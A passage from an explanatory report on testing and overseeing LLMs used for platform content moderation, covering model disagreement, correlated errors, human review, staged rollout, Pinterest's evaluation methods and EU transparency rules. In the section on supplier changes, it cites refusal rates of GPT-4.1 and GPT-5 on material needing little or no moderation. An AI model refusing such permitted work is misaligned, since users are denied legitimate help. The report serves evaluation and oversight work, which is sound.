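Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in a third of cases, but that overstates the disagreement. The 34 per cent includes statements on which only one of the 35 versions dissented, and it would grow if they trained more versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3 per cent of the statements. Where versions disagreed, on average about five took one side and 30 the other. The statements were also designed to be difficult, and the public model was right about only 58 per cent of those in one collection.

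Two other results are more worrying. The versions sometimes disagreed about statements that all the human annotators had judged the same way, so the disagreement didn't come only from ambiguous cases. With the second classifier, disagreement was more than twice as common for racist statements as for statements insulting women or men. A reviewer or user who sees only the deployed version's answer can't tell when an equally accurate version would have decided differently.

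LLMs from different companies can differ more than this. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap was widest for friendly sentences that contained a slur. When the slur was racial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 or more, while OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.14 or less.

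Some of these gaps look bigger than they are, because the scores aren't on a common scale. Mistral's service flags a sentence when the score passes about 0.63, and OpenAI's when it passes 0.40. The study also deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so it measured each model's own standard.

Newer models agree with each other much more when they receive the same written policy. In the Bluesky test by Majumdar and colleagues, agreement between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 was 0.78 on a measure similar to kappa for posts that Bluesky had moderated, and higher for the other groups of posts. When two models disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, so a reviewer can at least see, for example, that one model treated a post as a threat and the other as rudeness.

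A platform that rents its model may also get different decisions without having changed anything. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports undocumented changes over time in how companies' models moderate social issues. On material that the researchers thought needed little or no moderation, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. These were mostly refusals by chatbots, not removals from a platform. But if a supplier can change a model's behaviour without notice, a platform has to keep looking for new mistakes even after correcting the old ones.

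### Using a second model as the check

A platform could have one model check another's decisions and send only the disagreements to people. How well this works depends on whether the two models make mistakes on different posts. Suppose the first model makes 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. If a second model had the same error rate and its mistakes were unrelated, it would repeat only 250 of them, and the other 4,750 would show up as disagreements. If it instead got 60 per cent of those 5,000 posts wrong, 2,000 mistakes would show up and no person would see the other 3,000.

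The best evidence on this comes from outside moderation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which is discouraging because platforms would want to use those models.

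This 60 per cent doesn't carry over directly to moderation. A decision on whether to remove a post has only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same post. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that part of the overlap may be due to hard questions that many models fail. The cause makes little difference to a platform trying to find mistakes, though, because two models that misread a hard post still agree and nobody looks at it.

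Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check. Chance and Chang ran each model three times, and three of the models gave practically identical reasons every time. Changing the wording of the question or the order of the possible answers may reveal more, because research cited in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found that LLMs are sensitive to both. If a model removes a post only when "remove" is listed first, the post can be sent to a reviewer.

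Shared mistakes do more harm if several platforms use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave people worse off overall than noisier, independent judgments would, because the failures coincide. If one platform's model misreads a user's dialect, the user can normally move to another platform, but moving doesn't help if that platform uses the same model.

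### Approving each decision first

Having a person approve every decision sounds safer, but the person makes mistakes too. Let *p* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns by mistake. Approval reduces the number of mistakes only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions if a reviewer overturns 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Numbers are rounded.

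| Model's error rate | Mistakes before review | Corrected by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 50 | 54 |

This reviewer improves on a model that is wrong in a fifth of cases, but she adds more errors than she fixes when the model is wrong in less than about 8 per cent. Sending her only the doubtful cases keeps the error rate in her queue above that level, which is another argument for escalating those cases rather than having a person approve every decision.

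Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

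The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges for herself. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, describe earlier research on AI-assisted decisions as "mixed at best", partly because people could not tell when the AI was reliable. They cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied more on a model when it was given unfamiliar kinds of data, even though it performed worse on them. A reviewer who did the same would defer to the model most on new slang and unexpected events, where the platform most needs her to disagree. Professional moderators may do better than the participants in these experiments, especially on subjects they know well.

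A model's explanation may not help a reviewer much. Chance and Chang found that different models justified their decisions in very similar language, even when the decisions differed. After they added their definitions to the prompt, words from the definition of reclaimed use appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A reviewer who reads that a post "does not express pride or camaraderie" can tell which test the model was supposed to apply, but not whether it applied the test correctly.

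A reviewer's approval is most likely to improve accuracy when she has information the model lacked, such as who owns the shop or what the phrase means in that city, and has time to use it. If she sees the same text as the model, along with its verdict and a plausible reason, and has to clear a case every ten seconds, she will probably approve nearly every decision, which puts both *c* and *f* in the formula close to zero.

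A reviewer who overturns 1 per cent of the model's decisions may be checking an excellent model carefully or a poor one carelessly, and the overturn rate alone doesn't show which. To find out, the platform could mix 100 known mistakes into her queue and count how many she catches. It could also hide the model's verdict until she has made her own decision, which takes more time but gives her less opportunity to defer to the model.

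### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

People can choose in advance which kinds of posts a model may act on, instead of approving its decisions one by one. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. They compared it with the keyword rules that volunteer moderators on Reddit already write, which act on every comment containing a chosen word. Under conditional delegation, the system acts only if the comment contains the word and the model also classifies it as toxic. A moderator searches for a word, checks how the model classifies comments containing it, and adds the word to the list if the classifications look right.

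In an experiment with 240 people recruited online, these rules made the system's actions more precise than those of the model alone. The combination also beat keyword rules used without a model, but only when the model had been trained on comments from the same community. The participants' rules still improved a model trained elsewhere. The experiment used an older classifier, so a current LLM might do better in an unfamiliar community.

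Deciding which kinds of posts to leave to the model is a better use of people's time than approving each decision, because one judgment covers thousands of posts. It also works well for mistakes the model repeats. A moderator who knows that the model misreads a dialect phrase can keep it from deciding posts that contain the phrase and let it decide everything else. But she has to know about the phrase, and she has to look at enough examples. The model may appear reliable on a slur in 20 hostile comments and still misread the same slur when friends use it with each other.

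The experiment measured the actions' precision and coverage, but not how many violations the system missed. Comments the rules didn't cover received no action, as on Reddit today. Lai and colleagues had good reason to focus on precision. When they tested a version of their model that only reported comments to a Reddit community's moderators, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

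### Checking a sample afterwards

Platforms can also let the model act and have people check a random sample of its decisions later. This gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but is a poor way to find a mistake the model repeats on one kind of post. Suppose a model removes 500,000 posts in a week, 50,000 of them wrongly, and 1,000 of those mistakes come from the dialect phrase. A random sample of 1,000 removals will contain about 100 mistakes, and on average two will involve the phrase. Reviewers are unlikely to see a pattern in two posts, and each post may go to a different reviewer. The phrase raises the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points, while the sample's margin of error is about two points.

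With a larger random sample, the platform would have to review 10,000 posts to expect 20 examples. It could instead sample each region or language separately. If 10,000 of the removals came from the region where people use the phrase, a sample of 200 from there would also contain about 20. The reviewers would need to know how people in that region speak. Otherwise, they might misread the phrase as the model did and mark all 20 removals as correct.

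Reviewing a sample of removals also can't reveal violations that the system missed. In the earlier example with 10,000 posts, a reviewer would have to read about 200 of the posts left up to find one missed violation.

### What appeals leave out

Appeals take less staff time than sampling because users find the possible mistakes. Users can also supply information that a sample lacks, such as what the author of a post meant. But the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes a system makes, though platforms and journalists often use it as one.

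Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Appeals come from one in ten of the people whose posts were wrongly removed (100 appeals) and one in 50 of the others (180 appeals). Reviewers grant 80 of the 100 justified appeals and none of the rest. The platform could report that it reversed only 0.8 per cent of its removals, and a critic could point out that 29 per cent of appeals succeeded, but the true error rate is 10 per cent.

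Nobody can correct these figures without knowing what share of users appeal. For the Colombian cartoon, Meta told the Oversight Board the total number of removals but did not allow it to publish that total. If the software removed 2,000 copies, about one user in nine appealed, but if it removed 20,000, only about one in 93 did. Some people don't appeal because they don't understand the notice, don't care enough about the post, or don't expect anyone to listen. If speakers of the dialect appeal half as often as other users, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, the mistakes that affect them will seem half as common as they are.

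Others never learn that they have something to appeal. When a platform hides a reply or shows a post to fewer people, the author may see only that nobody responds, unless the platform sends a notice, as EU law requires. The cartoon in the Board's case had been on Facebook for 16 months and had three views when it was removed. Its author appealed, but many people would not have noticed that it was gone.

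The count also depends on who decides the appeals. If the same model rereads each post and confirms every removal, the platform will record no reversals and its error rate will appear to be zero. Human decisions aren't always right either. The cartoonist's defender lost his appeal because Meta found a second wrong reason to remove the post, so a count of successful appeals would not have included this mistake.

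Appeals also leave out most missed violations. Even when someone reports one, the report may not reach a person. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures OSB 1* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an AI-generated image on Instagram as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. After the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta removed the image, disabled the account that posted it, and added the image to a matching bank. Until then, a count of successful appeals would not have included this mistake.

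## What should be shown before a model gets more authority

Appeals and spot checks catch a model's mistakes only after they have affected users. A platform can catch many of them sooner through staged release. It gives the model a little authority, checks the results against a limit set beforehand, and adds authority only if the model stays within that limit.

### Five stages for one policy

Suppose a platform wants a model to enforce its rule on threats in English. In the first stage, reviewers handle reported posts as usual while the model judges the same posts, and nobody acts on its answers. An independent panel then settles the disagreements. This shows whether the model or the reviewers make fewer mistakes, and on which kinds of threat, as long as the panel's labels are sound. The platform should also include a random sample of unreported posts, because reported posts can't show how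 many harmless posts the model would flag among the rest.

The silent stage can't show how people react to the model, because users don't appeal decisions that have no effect or reword threats to get past a model that never acts. It also raises an ethical problem if the model flags a credible death threat that a reviewer has allowed. The platform can record both decisions and then immediately send the post to a second reviewer.

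The second stage is a randomised comparison. The platform randomly assigns accounts to two equal groups. The model decides reported posts from one group, and reviewers decide those from the other. During these few weeks the model can only hide a post, and a reviewer looks at each hidden post within a day. Because the assignment is random, the platform can compare how many people saw a threat before it disappeared, how many users appealed, and how many made another threat. The platform still won't learn much about rare disasters, or about attackers, who may need longer than a few weeks to find the model's weaknesses.

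In the third stage, the model acts alone on all English threats but can impose only penalties the platform can reverse, such as hiding a post or suspending an account for two days. People decide on permanent bans. The platform now learns whether the model keeps making the same mistake, whether users find wordings that fool it, and whether the staff can keep up with appeals. It doesn't learn how well the model would judge bans, which depend more on an account's history. A reversible penalty can still do permanent harm, as when Meta restricted No Kings accounts on a protest weekend.

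If the results are good, the fourth stage adds longer suspensions or more languages. People then check a random sample of decisions in each language every week, including decisions to leave posts up. These checks track the error rate over time, but they can easily miss a mistake confined to one phrase.

The last stage is withdrawal, and the platform has to decide in advance what would trigger it. Suppose it expects 5 per cent of removals to be wrong, checks 1,000 a week, and will withdraw the model if it finds 70 or more mistakes in a week's sample. If the true error rate stays at 5 per cent, there will be a false alarm about once in five years. If the rate doubles, the first weekly sample will almost certainly reach the threshold. But if the rate rises to 6 per cent, the sample will reach it in only about one week in ten, so the platform also has to watch the average over several months.

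Successful appeals can provide a second alarm. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three Meta employees, works out the theory but doesn't test it on data. A platform first declares an error budget, the share of removals it will allow to be wrong. Each successful appeal counts as a wrongful removal that the platform has admitted, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals, however few people appeal. In the paper's example, a platform with a budget of 3 per cent removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has exceeded its budget unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were goodwill gestures or mistakes. The alarm would sound once about 64 per cent of the successful appeals had come in.

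If this alarm does not go off, the platform has learned nothing, because it may have received or granted few appeals. The method also counts only reversals based on the original evidence, so it leaves out many mistakes caused by missing context. For example, it would not count the reversal if a shop owner got her post back by explaining that the pipes had burst.

Withdrawing a model's authority also requires people who can take over its cases. A platform that has ended its contracts with reviewers can't send thousands of threats a day back to them for review, whatever its rules say. A platform would have to keep enough trained reviewers, or tolerate a failing model while it hires them.

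### How Pinterest tests a model that measures violations

Pinterest has documented several of these checks for a model whose labels trigger no action against posts or users. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the daily share of views that go to posts breaking a given rule. Software draws a sample that favours widely seen and risky-looking posts, an LLM labels them using the written policy, and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. A wrong label slightly distorts a statistic, so passing Pinterest's tests doesn't show that a model is fit to penalise users.

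The tests begin with a golden set of posts that policy specialists have labelled. Software picks the posts least like those already in the set, so that the specialists spend their time on unfamiliar cases (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). Pinterest also compares the LLM's results with the majority decision of three reviewers, and launches the measurement only if the differences fall within limits that vary by policy.

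After launch, people label a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest runs two other checks. It tests the model on the newest posts in the golden set, where a lower score suggests that users have started posting things the model doesn't understand. It also runs the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. Those posts haven't changed, so a lower score points to a fault in the software or an unannounced change in the model.

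Pinterest worries most about the model flagging harmless posts, because violations are so rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million views go to violating posts, and the model flags 90 per cent of those views but also 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It counts 900 real violations and 999 false ones, so the measured prevalence is almost twice the true figure. People have to label a great many harmless posts to check such a low rate of false flags.

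Dobi and colleagues conclude that the system performs on par with human review. Its accuracy was within about 3.2 per cent of a reviewer's, and its F1 score within about 0.5 per cent. Both figures match those for GPT-4.1 in Tian and colleagues' table, where the model's false-flag rate was 20 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's. The gap was probably smaller on ordinary posts, because the golden set contains many hard cases. But this model would have passed a test that set a tolerance limit only on F1, and a platform that removed posts based on its flags alone would have harmed many innocent users.

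### A new model needs a new test

Pinterest's later results are better, but they depend heavily on the choice of model. The table shows differences from a single trained reviewer in percentage points, using the specialists' labels as the reference. A false flag is a harmless post that the labeller marked as a violation.

| Labeller | Policy A: violations found | Policy A: false flags | Policy B: violations found | Policy B: false flags |
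|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three LLM decisions | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

If a platform replaced Gemini with Claude for policy A, it would miss 180 more of every 1,000 violations and wrongly flag 60 fewer of every 1,000 harmless posts. Claude wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts than a reviewer under policy A but more under policy B, so testing a model on one policy isn't enough to judge it on another. Dobi and colleagues call a golden-set test after every model update "non-negotiable", even for a system that only produces statistics. The reasons for testing are stronger when the new model would suspend accounts.

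A new prompt should be tested too. Under policy A, the version of GPT-5.4 in the table found 8.0 points fewer violations than a reviewer, but with the complete policy document the model found 2.0 points more. Its false-flag rate rose from 2.7 points below the reviewer's to 2.3 points above. Tian and colleagues describe engineers revising a prompt and testing it on the golden set until it reaches a target. A prompt tuned this way may work better on those posts than on new ones, so the final test should use labels the engineers haven't seen.

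When a policy changes, Pinterest's specialists label the golden set again under the new rule. Comparing the old and new labels shows which posts the change affects, and the company then tests its reviewers and models against the new labels. A platform can change an LLM's instructions in a minute, but its existing evidence about accuracy still applies to the old wording, so relabeling and retesting take away some of the speed that makes LLMs attractive.

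Repeating all five stages for each small update would be excessive. The platform could run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and have people review only the cases where their answers differ. If the new version makes no more mistakes than the old one on those cases, and its mistakes don't fall on one group of users, it could take over at the old version's stage. A different underlying model should go back to silent decisions first, even if its average score is higher.

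### How many cases a test needs

Suppose again that reviewers err on 10 per cent of cases and the model, with Meta's reported improvement, on 8.7 per cent. Researchers usually want a test with 80 per cent power, which means that it detects a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of cases in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.087 × 0.913 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.087)² ≈ 7,900.

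The first number in the formula comes from the significance level and the second from the power. The difference between the error rates matters most, because halving it makes the test about four times as large.

The silent stage needs fewer cases because the model and the reviewers judge the same posts. If the model repeats half of the reviewers' mistakes, about 4,000 posts are enough, and the panel has to settle only the 350 or so on which the model and the reviewers disagree.

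| What the platform wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate of 8.7% against 10%, in separate groups | 7,900 per group |
| The same difference, with both judging the same posts | about 4,000 in all |
| Error rate of 4.35% against 5%, in separate groups | 16,600 per group |
| Error rate below 5% | 59 without a mistake |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 without a mistake |
| Error rate below 0.1% | about 3,000 without a mistake |

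The last three rows instead concern whether the model's error rate is below a fixed limit. If its true error rate were 0.1 per cent or more, the chance of getting 3,000 random cases right in a row would be no more than about 5 per cent. This test is hard to pass even for a model that errs on only 0.05 per cent of cases, half the limit, which would get through 3,000 without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time. The reference labels must also be almost perfect. If the panel is wrong on one case in 200, even a flawless model will appear to make 15 mistakes.

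A good result in English is weak evidence that a model can judge threats in Portuguese or nudity in Hindi. Testing all 1,000 combinations of 50 languages and 20 policies takes 3 million cases, or 3,000 per combination. With three reviewers for each case, at the invented price of $1 per review used earlier, this would cost $9 million. A company that hopes to save billions could afford that, even several times a year.

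A platform can't buy enough real cases in a small language. If users report ten threats a week in a language, collecting 3,000 takes almost six years, and the platform will have replaced the model several times by then. It could combine related languages, but that assumes the model makes similar mistakes in all of them, and the average would hide mistakes on a phrase that is friendly in only one. It could also translate English test posts, but those would contain no local slang.

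Accepting a higher error rate helps more. In six weeks the same language produces 60 cases, enough to show an error rate below 5 per cent if the model gets them all right. That might justify temporarily hiding a threat, but it would be weak evidence for permanent bans. So for small languages, the realistic choice is usually to keep the model at an early stage, where it alerts people or takes temporary action. The platform should publish which languages it has tested, so users know whether a claim about average accuracy applies to their language.

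### Who sets the limit and which penalties stay with people

Calculation alone can't determine how many wrongful bans are acceptable. A platform would tend to choose a number that suits its budget. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the company being measured also chooses the sample size, how cases are divided, and the standard for granting appeals, all of which affect whether an alarm sounds. They want someone outside the company to fix these in advance. A regulator or an independent board could do so for severe penalties, after hearing from people who have lost accounts and people who have received threats. Platforms could set their own limits for milder penalties if they publish them before the test.

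Some decisions should stay with people, either because a model can't be tested on them properly or because mistakes are hard to undo. A country has too few presidential candidates to provide 3,000 test cases, and a mistake about one could affect an election. Police reports and accusations of child exploitation are hard to take back. The case is less clear for permanent bans, because there are plenty to test on and a reviewer may err more often than the model. It is still sensible for the model to suspend an account briefly before a person decides, as suggested earlier, if that person has time to read the account's history.

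Agarwal and colleagues list what a platform would have to publish for outsiders to check its target. The list includes the policy, language and period covered, the number of removals, how many of them users could appeal, how many the platform reversed, and how many violations it confirmed after first leaving them up. The platform would also give the target, the date it was set, and the source of each accuracy figure. The model and prompt versions belong on the list too, because without them a reader can't tell whether the tested system is still in use.

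### What outsiders can check in Europe

EU law already requires platforms to report much of this information, but it doesn't require them to set an accuracy target, so nobody can say whether a platform's accuracy fell short. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first EU reports to use a common template. In its report for the second half of 2025, Facebook gave a recall of 52 per cent and a precision of 96 per cent. Missing nearly half of all violations may be a failure, or it may be necessary to keep mistaken removals low.

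The figures are also hard to compare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' posts and 99.96 per cent for advertisements, which suggests that it measured different things. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, so a problem with Swedish posts in Finland could go unnoticed in the figures for the whole country. Facebook and Instagram also described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU's database.

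The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that has itself audited TikTok, counted one positive opinion, one positive opinion with comments, and 19 negative ones among the 2024 reports. It found that results were improving but that platforms still had difficulty with content moderation and transparency reporting.

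Auditors do find faults, but they are checking whether platforms meet their legal obligations. In the 2025 report published by X, the auditor's job is to obtain reasonable assurance that the service complies with specified requirements. A platform could comply with its duty to publish an error rate and still have a model that misreads a dialect. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for hardly explaining how they interpreted the obligations they were checking. The four audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok examined in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) came to a total of about 180 pages, for services that make millions of moderation decisions. To test a model, auditors would have to draw their own sample of posts and have independent people label them.

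Researchers could do this work if they had the data. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish regulator responsible for many of the largest platforms, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, or a regulator can vet them and request restricted data on their behalf. Public data is of limited use in judging removals, because removed posts are no longer public. The test on Bluesky was easier because the platform mostly labels posts and leaves them up.

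The second route has been slow. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven conditions, including proof that the applicants were independent of commercial interests (DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026. A day later, Brandstätter reported that no researcher had yet obtained access (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). The law firm Matheson also found that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data from a platform (*Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*).

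In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and in July 2026 it accepted X's promise of free access and faster vetting. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) notes that, until then, a tracker of applications to X had recorded no researcher obtaining direct access. X has six months to carry out the changes and must then submit an external audit. The EU's board of national regulators considered the audit measures insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

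### Meta's rule and the open research questions

Meta's condition that a system must beat current methods in all tests corresponds to the silent stage, and Meta also promises a phased rollout and continuous monitoring. It says every model must meet "specific accuracy benchmarks", which should mean a new test for Muse Spark after the switch from Gemini. But Meta's policy page doesn't include the benchmarks, a commitment to a randomised comparison, or an error rate at which reviewers would get their cases back. Meta says teams can quickly adjust or refine a model if problems arise, but the model would keep making decisions while engineers look for the fault. Withdrawing it would protect users in the meantime.

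Even a platform that followed the whole programme would face questions that nobody has answered well. Dave Willner, who co-founded the company that sells the CoPE model, gave the Stanford conference a list of them, which Bernard reports:

- How well do these models moderate in other languages and cultures?
- Could other ways of training them produce better results?
- How should platforms cope with the complicated sets of rules that LLMs make possible?
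- At what point should a model intervene with a user, so that the intervention works and people accept it?

Silent tests can help with the first three if the test posts are varied enough. They should include posts that quote an insult to condemn it. Kristina Gligoric of Johns Hopkins University told the same conference that LLMs, including recent commercial ones, failed to distinguish such counterspeech from the original insult in at least 15 to 20 per cent of cases. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors substantially. A platform would have to add such posts to what Pinterest calls the golden set before it could tell whether its own prompt had the same fault.

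Willner's last question needs a randomised comparison, because it concerns what people do after a decision. A platform could warn some users before they post, hide other users' posts afterwards, and compare how many in each group break the rule again. Matthew Katsaros of Yale reported that people tend to trust automated moderation less than human moderation, but that LLMs can build trust when they explain decisions and guide users through the rules. Those experiments asked people to imagine losing a post, and users who actually lose one may react differently.

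### Harm during the wait

Every week of testing allows some harm that a good model would have prevented. If Meta's system really stops 5,000 login scams a day that its reviewers had missed, a silent test of 12 weeks would let 420,000 of them through. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports targets of online abuse, found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content it reported, even after complaints and, in many cases, outside dispute proceedings. The group judged for itself what was illegal, and its result doesn't show that a model would have done better. But the result is a reason not to assume that keeping the present system during a test is safe.

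The delay can be much shorter than 12 weeks in a widely used language. With 1,000 reported threats a day, a platform would have the 4,000 cases for a silent test in four days and the 15,800 for a randomised comparison in about 16 days, though the panel would need extra time to label them. The platform could also start scam moderation at the third stage and let the model block a suspicious login page for a few hours while a person checks it. If the model was wrong, a legitimate shop would lose some business but keep its account.

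Requiring evidence before giving a model more authority doesn't help everyone equally. A persistent scammer could return after each short suspension until a person approved a ban, and in a small language the evidence for stronger action might take years to collect. If nobody at the platform reads that language now, there is no human review for the model to outperform. The platform could instead let the model hide apparent threats for a day from the outset and pay a few speakers of the language to check them, starting with the most viewed posts.
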